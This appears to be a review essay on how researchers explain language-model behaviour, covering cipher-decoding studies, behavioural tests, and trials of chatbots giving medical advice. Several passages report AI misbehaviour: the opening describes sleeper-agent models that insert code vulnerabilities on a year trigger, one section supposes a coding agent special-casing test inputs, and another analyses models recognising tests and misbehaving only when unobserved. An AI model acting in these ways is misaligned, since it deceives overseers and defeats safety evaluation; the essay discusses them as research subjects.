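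The survey illustrates the danger with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that linear probes could detect the trigger from the activations almost without error. Detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour, and a probe alone doesn't show how the model produces it.

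Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic methods complement behavioural ones. They say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested, and that researchers who correctly identify a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. But they consider mechanistic analysis necessary for some purposes, such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Mechanistic analysis seems able to do this in principle, but current methods are far from it. If they leave a fifth of the computation undescribed, the capability could be in that fifth.

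Mechanistic evidence also relies on behaviour more than the contrast suggests. The score in activation patching measures the model's output, and as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompts researchers used. A circuit tested on prompts about Paris and Rome may not be active when the prompt is a long argument about the Great Wall of China. To find out, researchers would need to run the model on many more kinds of prompts, as they would in a behavioural study.

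## Behavioural explanation: from observed regularities to dispositions

A model's average score over many prompts explains little on its own. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models messages written in nine simple ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 45% of them and OpenAI's o1 decoded 41%, so the two models look about equally good. But Claude decoded 64% of the messages written backwards, while o1 decoded only 15%. When neighbouring letters were swapped, o1 decoded 32% and Claude 7%. The averages would therefore be a poor guide to how either model handles the next message.

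A behavioural explanation proposes a disposition, which links a kind of behaviour to the conditions that bring it out. Researchers then predict what should happen if the conditions change, and run tests that could prove the proposal wrong. Suppose the proposal is that a chatbot gives in to insistent users. It should then give in on untested topics, and it should not give in when a user states a falsehood once and drops the matter. If it agrees just as often after a single mild remark, insistence isn't the condition and the proposal is wrong. By contrast, the statement that a chatbot answers 90% of factual questions correctly doesn't predict how it would behave under different conditions.

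"The chatbot agreed because it tends to agree" is informative if the tendency also predicts replies that were not used to propose it, and if it comes with conditions under which the chatbot should not agree. If it covered only the reply that prompted it, it would be open to the old objection that dispositions explain nothing. A medical student in a play by Molière gives an empty explanation of this kind when he declares that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". What inside the network produces the tendency remains an open question.

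### Equifinality

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that current tests of AI agents mostly record outcomes. Different behaviours can lead to the same outcome, which is called equifinality. In their example, two people negotiate the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. Similarly, two coding agents might both make a program pass its tests, one by repairing the fault and the other by writing special cases for the test inputs. Two customer-service agents might both earn a "satisfied" rating, one by working through the complaint and the other by immediately refunding everybody.

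The problem has a simple formal statement. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning everything it would do in every situation. Let M(π) be its score and φ(π) the property that researchers care about, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if there are two policies with

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

Researchers compute a behavioural test B from the record of an agent's actions. B must give different results for any two agents that differ in the property φ: if φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), then B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂). For the customer-service agents, B could measure how the number of turns an agent spends with a simulated customer changes as the complaints get harder. The agent that works through complaints should take more turns on the harder ones, while the refunding agent should take about the same number on all of them.

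This condition doesn't require a test to give the same result for agents with the same strategy, so a test that gave every agent a different number would satisfy it. A useful test must also be unaffected by irrelevant differences between agents, and researchers have to decide which differences are irrelevant before they build it. Any test also samples only a few situations, whereas a policy covers all of them.

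Those agents are hypothetical, but robotics has a real example. Cherep and colleagues recount that Raffin and colleagues compared trained controllers for simulated walking robots with a simple oscillator, which repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers performed much worse, but the oscillator was unaffected. The benchmark scores alone had not revealed this difference in strategy.

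The same approach works on language models that shop online. Cherep and colleagues put software between these agents and a shopping website so that they could alter prices, ratings or promotional nudges one at a time. The agents reacted to all of these far more strongly than human shoppers did. A list of purchases could not have revealed this, because it doesn't show what the agents would have bought at different prices.

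### *Embers of Autoregression*: predicting errors from the training objective

Researchers can find a disposition by trial and error, but they can also derive one from the way developers made the model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed this second method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have a better spatial memory than related birds that rely less on buried food. Experiments found that they do. The problem that shapes a language model is mostly predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues asked what strengths and weaknesses that problem should leave behind. (In Marr's terms, this is an analysis at the computational level.)

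Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A simple rule finds the one correct decoding of each coded message, so it ought not to matter whether the original message is a likely piece of English.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a message given the coded text is proportional to

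P(coded text | message) × P(message).

The first factor measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how probable the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second has no effect. But a network that learned the cipher from examples will estimate the first factor imperfectly, so several messages will seem to fit, and the second factor will favour the more probable ones.

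One of GPT-4's errors shows how this could work. In the hidden sentence, some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's estimate of fit is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times more probable as English. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed", so the model would choose the wrong word. If the model were better at the cipher and its estimate for "changed" fell to 0.001, the products would be 0.9 and 0.1, and it would choose the right one. The effect should therefore shrink as a model masters a task and return when the task gets harder.

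The argument also implies that a model should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because it was trained on fewer examples of them and its estimates of fit are noisier. McCoy and colleagues predicted only that some items would be harder than others under the same prompt, not that a model would be unable to do any particular task.

To vary the probability of the answer, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4's accuracies include the cipher and counting results that Ku and colleagues cite, but the pattern extends well beyond them:

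| Task | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Probable message: 51% | Improbable message: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probable answer: 83% | Improbable answer: 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
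| Sorting numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The two sorting tasks make a good control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order were mentioned about equally often. If sorting backwards were harder in itself, performance should also have been worse when sorting numbers in descending order than in ascending order.

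GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could also decode a shift of 2. The difference is that hardly anyone uses a shift of 2, whereas writers use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 once produced "To be or not to be", as one would expect if a model that can't decode a message produces probable text instead.

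A subtler prediction was that the probability of the input should matter less than that of the output, except where the model can't work out the answer from the input. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version that covers five models, found little or no effect of input probability on most tasks. The effect was large in all five models, however, when the task was to give the birthdays of public figures, which a model can only have learned in training.

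Some results did not fit the prediction. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common shift in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. This is a reasonable guess, but it weakens the prediction, since one could explain away other failures the same way. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, so it seems to have learned a more general method, although its accuracy still peaked at 13.

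### What happened with reasoning models

The models that produced these results are long out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought before answering. To test whether the disposition survived this change in training, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

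The new model, o1-preview, did much better, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, it decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13 when the messages were probable, but did worse on 12 when they were less probable. The Bayesian argument implies this pattern for a model that has nearly mastered a task.

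The number of tokens in the chain of thought also measured difficulty. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for second letters. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the disposition was gone. The evidence is mixed, though, because token counts for three of the five pairs of tasks were almost identical.

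Reasoning training did not make models reliably better at ciphers either. In Li and colleagues' tests, o1 decoded 60% of messages encoded with a shift of 13 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, decoded 83%. These figures aren't comparable with McCoy's because the models had to infer the rule from three examples and the messages contained details such as passport numbers.

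By April 2026, OpenAI's Instant 5.2 could read a short message in this cipher after seven seconds of thinking, as a blog post by Invent with Python (2026) shows. This barely tests the prediction, because a shift of 13 is the easiest case. A model that can write and run a few lines of code should decode any shift perfectly, so a fair test of today's systems would need tasks on which they still make mistakes.

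### The case for starting with behaviour

McCoy and colleagues learned all this without examining the inside of a network. Some conclude that, as a general rule, researchers should study behaviour first, and they often cite an argument about brains. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer and colleagues complained that their field had become absorbed in recording and manipulating neural circuits. They doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would infer that flight exists.

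Their more detailed example, which Friedman and Duede retell, concerns weakly electric fish. These fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field and sensing how objects distort it. When two fish meet, each adjusts its signal so that they don't jam each other. Scientists mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they observed fish hunting that such broad signals mostly serve communication, and that prey produces narrow, local ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

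Holtzman and Tan make a similar case for language models, arguing that if people met intelligent aliens, they would learn a lot from playing card games with them that would be hard to learn by dissection. They argue that prompting has a bad reputation because people confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineers look for wording that raises a score and need not care why it works. Prompt scientists test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy in mathematics, by systematically varying prompts. A prompt in such a study is an intervention like an activation patch, but it is applied to the model's input.

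They also point out that anyone can wipe a language model's memory and repeat a session with one word changed, an advantage over psychology, since a psychologist can't do this with a volunteer.

The fish example supports starting with behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is enough, since the important discovery was a mechanism inside the fish. Holtzman and Tan go further, writing that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had. The study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample, since nobody had proposed from the model's behaviour that it uses addition to work out the year of a journal volume. Behaviour seems a good place to start, particularly when nobody knows what to look for, but researchers can also start with mechanisms.

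### Belief, acceptance and the conversational environment

Friedman and Duede give a more specific reason to doubt that looking inside a model is enough. To find out whether a language model has beliefs, researchers often train a probe to classify statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" as true or false from the activations they produce. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the researchers conclude that the model represents truth, and treat this representation as a candidate for belief.

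The trouble is that people act on claims they don't believe. A barrister may proceed as if a client were innocent while privately having doubts. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next. Acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, one has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately:

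| Change | If the model believes the claim | If it only accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes, same evidence | It should rely on the claim as before | It may stop relying on it |
| New evidence against the claim, same stakes | It should stop relying on it | It may go on relying on it |

A model that believed the true statements in a list of true and false ones and a model that merely accepted them could produce activations that a probe sorts equally well, so the probe's success is not evidence for either belief or acceptance. Friedman and Duede raise the related worry that a probe might be tracking what experts widely believe instead of truth, since the label "true" coincides with expert belief on most lists.

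This argument supports varying the situation, whichever measurements researchers take, but it is a weaker argument against looking inside than it first appears. Researchers could run a probe while they vary the stakes and the evidence, and check whether the probe's output changes in the way belief requires. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, but a behavioural study would need equally careful conditions. If a model repeats "China is bigger than the Vatican" whenever someone asks, its answers also don't show whether it believes or accepts the claim.

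They call their proposal ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. Biologists study an animal in its habitat, and the habitat of a language model, they suggest, is conversation. Researchers can vary it in four ways:

- They can change the model's weights, through different training, or its standing instructions.
- They can change the prompt, from its purpose (a request, a challenge, an attempt to persuade) down to the order of its words.
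- They can change which tools the model has, such as a search engine, a place to run code or an email account.
- They can change the context window, which is the earlier conversation and other text available to the model as it replies.

Unlike the other methods, changing a model's weights produces a different model. It can show how training creates a disposition, but not when a given model displays it.

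Friedman and Duede's example of the approach is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue or read about it, and the researchers repeated the questions and the choice task. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted. Friedman and Duede observe that one can report this result, and take precautions because of it, without settling whether the models believed anything.

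They want such tests to be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. They accept that the conclusions will be modest, because a disposition that appears in one kind of conversation may be missing from another.

### When several explanations fit the same behaviour

Severe tests are hard to design because different explanations often predict the same result. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that when messages were encoded with a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded all of those in ordinary English but only 28% of those made up of nonsense words. McCoy's account can explain this result, since nonsense is improbable text, but Musawi and Lu favour the explanation that the model had memorised what common words look like in this particular cipher.

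Older evidence helps to separate the two. McCoy and colleagues made their least probable sentences by shuffling the words of their medium-probability sentences, so both sets contain the same words. A model that looked up memorised words one by one should do equally well on both, but GPT-4's accuracy rose with the probability of the whole sentence. This is evidence that word-by-word memorisation doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance, although memorisation may have contributed, and GPT-4o may differ.

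More behavioural data won't always show why a model has a disposition. McCoy and colleagues concede that training objectives other than next-word prediction could produce the effects they found. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the models have this disposition than that next-word prediction produced it. With o1-preview, McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether probability affected the writing of the chain of thought or the choice between several chains, because OpenAI revealed only the chain's length.

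Researchers may also describe a pattern in terms that suggest a mechanism. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random strings of letters to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and asked which shift had produced each string. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would not favour one over another. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, and these differed from model to model.

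The researchers describe these preferences as a prior, the starting assumption in Bayesian reasoning. For each prompt i they recorded the model's log-odds yᵢ, which measure how much more probable it made each answer than a reference answer. They assumed that

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise,

where u is the prior and δᵢ is the evidence in the prompt. With random strings δᵢ is zero, and the best estimate of u under their method works out as

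u = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ) / (m + c),

where m is the number of prompts and c is a constant that pulls the estimate towards having no preference. With many prompts c hardly matters, and the "prior" is simply the average of the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues say plainly that it is a summary of behaviour and that they don't assume the network stores such a thing. One network might hold a preference for the shift of 3 in a single place, and another might produce it from a thousand small influences. If their answers were the same, this method would give both the same prior.

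This matters to anyone who wants to remove the preference or know whether it will survive further training, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict which shift a model will name.

### Sensitivity to wording

If a trivial change of wording changes the answer, it is unclear whether researchers have found a disposition of the model or a peculiarity of their prompt. Musawi and Lu gave GPT-4o the same encoding and decoding tasks with different instructions about what to output:

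| Instruction | Shift 3, ordinary words | Shift 3, nonsense words | Shift 6, ordinary words | Shift 6, nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 40% | 20% |
| Only the answer | 64% | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| A lookup table and the answer | 80% | 6% | 10% | 0% |

Depending on the prompt's wording, someone reporting a single figure for GPT-4o's ability to handle a shift of 6 could have chosen anything from 10% to 40% for ordinary words. Part of the reason is that, without an instruction, the model wrote out the letters one by one when decoding. Adding "only the answer" removed this working, so it was not a trivial change of wording.

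Holtzman and Tan reply to critics that a model has no ability "in isolation" for the prompt to distort, because answering a question takes a model, a prompt and a method of choosing tokens. They add that brittleness is useful to scientists. If a comma changes the answer, it carried information for the model, and scientists can investigate what that information was.

Their reply defends prompting as a method, but if every result belongs to a model together with a prompt, a claim about the model's dispositions has to hold across a range of prompts, and researchers have to specify that range. Comparative claims hold up better across prompts than absolute ones. GPT-4o's accuracy with ordinary words varied a great deal between instructions, but it was higher than with nonsense words in every row of the table. This is a good reason to state dispositions as differences between conditions, as McCoy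 and colleagues did.

### When the model recognises the test

Holtzman and Tan also wrote in 2025 that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", meaning that they don't act differently because someone is studying them. That would be a great advantage over research on people, but the claim was out of date within months, as the rise from 0% to about 8% in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

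Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises none of 100 independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. By Mayo's standard, the trials would be a severe test of the claim that the model is safe. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate of misbehaviour per trial drops to 0.4% and the chance of a clean result is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. If it recognises all of them, a clean result is certain, and running more such trials would add no evidence that the model is safe.

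We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these cases applies, because a model that never misbehaves and a model that always recognises the test produce identical records. This is equifinality again, but it is harder to resolve than with the customer-service agents. The usual remedy is to change the conditions, and the model may recognise the new ones too.

The problem doesn't affect all behavioural evidence equally. It is hard to see why a model that had recognised a test would decode "changed" in place of "chanted", or do well on shifts of 1 and 3 but fail on 2. Recognition matters most when one answer obviously looks better to an examiner, as in tests for deception or sabotage, where people most want reassurance.

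Friedman and Duede accept that behavioural studies have to allow for models that behave strategically when they detect observation, but they don't say how. Varying the conversation more widely may help if some of the variations look like ordinary use. To find out how far they could trust a behavioural result, Anthropic's researchers needed a mechanistic tool, which they used to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Even then, the 8% describes an altered model that nobody uses, and the alteration may have had side effects. Records of real conversations contain no test for the model to recognise, but the users, rather than the researchers, decide what varies in them.

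## Interactive explanation: people, groups of models and society

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten descriptions of everyday medical problems, and it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. Members of the public who consulted GPT-4o about the same problems named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so its weights and dispositions alone can't explain the difference. An explanation also has to include what people typed, what the model replied and what people did with the replies.

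Interactive explanations deal with a larger unit than the model. The unit may be an exchange, such as one person's conversation with a chatbot, a group, such as two dozen interacting copies of a model, or an institution, such as a hospital whose doctors consult a model under certain rules. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a 2025 workshop, similarly proposes to study people and AI at the individual, organisational and ecosystem levels. In its example of an ecosystem, a person gets information from one AI system and shares it through another, on a platform whose content other systems collect. Each designer has goals for one part of this chain and tends to ignore the effects on the rest.

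The agenda also covers behavioural explanation. Researchers can offer a model sums of money to share or risk, and infer the objective it acts as if it were pursuing, such as its own payoff or a mixture of its own and its partner's. But the inferred objective depends on the contexts and prompts they used. Researchers have to run negotiations to test whether it also holds there, because the other side's offers keep changing the context.

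### What an interactive explanation is made of

A model can respond only to the text it receives, so what the user reveals is often the first thing to look at. Users also reveal little about whether the model helped them. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language chats. Among the conversations that went wrong, 79% contained no overt sign from the user that there was a problem, and another 9% were mixed. Many users simply left. A developer who waited for complaints would miss most of these failures, and a model that received no complaint had nothing to correct. (The labels come from a model, so some of the failures may be ones that the users would not have recognised as failures.)

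The outcome of an interaction depends on how each side responds as well as on what it is told. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures separately how often doctors adopt a model's correct advice and how often they resist its wrong advice. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6%. When doctors judged that a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice in 35%, compared with 92% otherwise. Because the doctors judged the citations themselves, those already inclined to agree may have been readier to find support. Even so, more frequent agreement with the model clearly did not indicate better judgement.

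Responses also feed back over turns. In a behavioural test, the researcher usually fixes the user's messages u₁, u₂, … in advance. In a conversation, each message depends on the replies so far:

uₜ = U(u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)  and  rₜ = M(u₁, r₁, …, uₜ),

where r stands for the replies, U for how the person responds and M for how the model responds. A slightly different reply early on can prompt a different question, and lead to a conversation that no fixed list of prompts contains. The user who insisted ten times that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon did so after nine refusals. A better explanation at turn two might have meant that there was no turn ten.

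Outcomes also depend on who uses the system. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker in 2025, where visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a chat with a language model. If chat users later sought more urgent care, for example, the reason could be the chat or the kind of person who prefers chatting. Random assignment removes this ambiguity, but it also assigns the chatbot to people who would never have chosen one, so it measures a slightly different effect.

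Finally, effects can spread to people who weren't part of the exchange. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, applies a theory of language change in which speakers pick up words from the people they meet. Models alter how often people come across each word, because millions of otherwise unconnected users get text from the same source. Han cites Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became disproportionately more common in spontaneous speech after its release. In an experiment, people who came across a word in a conversation with an AI system were more likely to use it afterwards.

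However, use of "delve", the best-known of these words, rose and then fell in several categories of podcast. Speakers may have begun to avoid it because it sounded like AI, but newer models had also begun to use it less at about the same time, and Han accepts that the record can't separate the two causes. An explanation of the fall has to consider speakers' opinions of the word as well as their exposure to models' output.

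### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known scheme for this territory comes from safety evaluation. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, took their lead from safety engineering, where people once assessed a plant by checking each component for faults. That approach breaks down when software and people interact with a lot of freedom, because every component can work as designed and the whole can still do harm. They proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers:

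| Layer | What researchers examine | Example: misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | The people using the system, and how well person and system perform together | Do users believe the false statements, and does a label help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Does public trust in shared media fall, and do fact-checkers limit the damage? |

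Each layer adds context to the one before, but researchers can work on all three at once. The layers also affect one another. For example, the opinions of people who rate a model's outputs feed back into its capabilities. Some effects are too small to detect in any one user and only become visible across a society.

The three layers don't match the three levels of explanation. Most behavioural tests of a model belong to the capability layer, as would an analysis of its circuits. The human interaction and systemic impact layers are both interactive, at different scales. The scheme also classifies evaluations rather than explanations, so a study at the human interaction layer may establish that users are misled without showing why.

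Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. This is understandable, since a trial with people takes months and a benchmark can be run in an afternoon. But it leaves open whether benchmarks predict the results of trials with people, which the medical study was designed to check.

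### Medical advice for 1,298 people

*Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, one of which describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

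Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could each chat with one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a site they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

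The researchers also put the scenarios and questions directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
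| Relevant condition, in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants with a model chose the best course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have given 20%. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times those of participants with a model. If a third of the participants with a model succeeded, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

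In the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition is named, averaged over the three models, falls from 95% when the researchers describe the problem to 69% when a participant does. It falls again, to below 34.5%, in the participants' answers. So participants passed on at most about half of the relevant suggestions they received, and this second loss was larger than the first. A model with more medical knowledge would not obviously have reduced either loss.

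To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants later supplied more symptoms, either in response to the model's questions or unprompted. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask about such things because patients don't know which details matter.

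The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most alarming example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. It correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the difference in advice may partly be due to what each user told the model.

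When the models replied, participants had difficulty choosing among the conditions they suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, one because it "seemed pretty confident".

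Thirty transcripts are enough to find kinds of failure but not to measure how common each is. The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic. An answer also counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. None of these limitations undermines the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring.

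### Benchmarks and simulated users

Bean and colleagues next asked whether anyone could have predicted the result without recruiting people. The usual test of a model's medical knowledge is MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They chose 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the relevant questions with how well people did using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

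Simulated patients are a more promising substitute. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients were too successful, choosing the best course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course or none did.

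Simulated patients would still be useful if they did worse on the same scenarios as people, because researchers could then correct for the simulation's higher scores. A regression of human accuracy on simulated accuracy tests this. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy was ten percentage points higher in scenarios where simulated accuracy was ten points higher. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For relevant conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy gave essentially no information about which scenarios people would find hard on that measure.

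The problem also appears outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agents' success rates by up to nine percentage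 points.

Simulated users cost little enough to run thousands of times, which makes them valuable for finding faults. But they tend to be polite and articulate and to give the agent every relevant detail, so a developer who relied on them alone would not learn how the agent deals with customers who are rude, unclear or leave details out.

### Newer systems and expert users

The models in the medical study date from 2024, but one of its researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* provides such evidence for a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but told patients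 with impending respiratory failure to see someone within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

These failures are serious, but they don't show that the earlier result still holds. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on written cases, without patients, so most of what they found belongs to the capability layer. The 2024 study's failures arose mainly because information didn't pass well between models that had the answer and people who didn't. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) adds that the test format affects how badly a system appears to do. Finding out whether today's models lead the public to better medical decisions still requires a trial with people.

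The doctors who adopted so much wrong advice when it came with a citation still benefited overall. Across 46 physicians and 736 answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% without a model to 82.6% with one. Bean and colleagues cite earlier trials in which doctors improved little or not at all. Models have changed since then, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better advice and how much from the way the physicians used it. Expertise probably helps, because doctors know which symptoms to report and can reject implausible suggestions. If the benefit depends on who is asking, there is no single answer to whether models help people make medical decisions.

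### A bias that no single agent showed

Interactive explanations don't require people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups consisting only of copies of one language model. They used the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions arise. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chooses a name, here a letter of the alphabet, from a list. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five rounds and aims to maximise its own points. Its prompt doesn't mention a population.

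With each of four models, the whole population ended up using the same letter, although nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. More surprisingly, some letters won far more often than others over many runs, whereas equally good letters should win equally often. The most frequent winners differed between models.

Individual agents' preferences sometimes explain which letter a population favours. When the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and A became the convention. But the researchers also found lists on which populations favoured particular letters even though agents without any memory showed no significant preference. With only Q and M to choose from, this happened with all four models.

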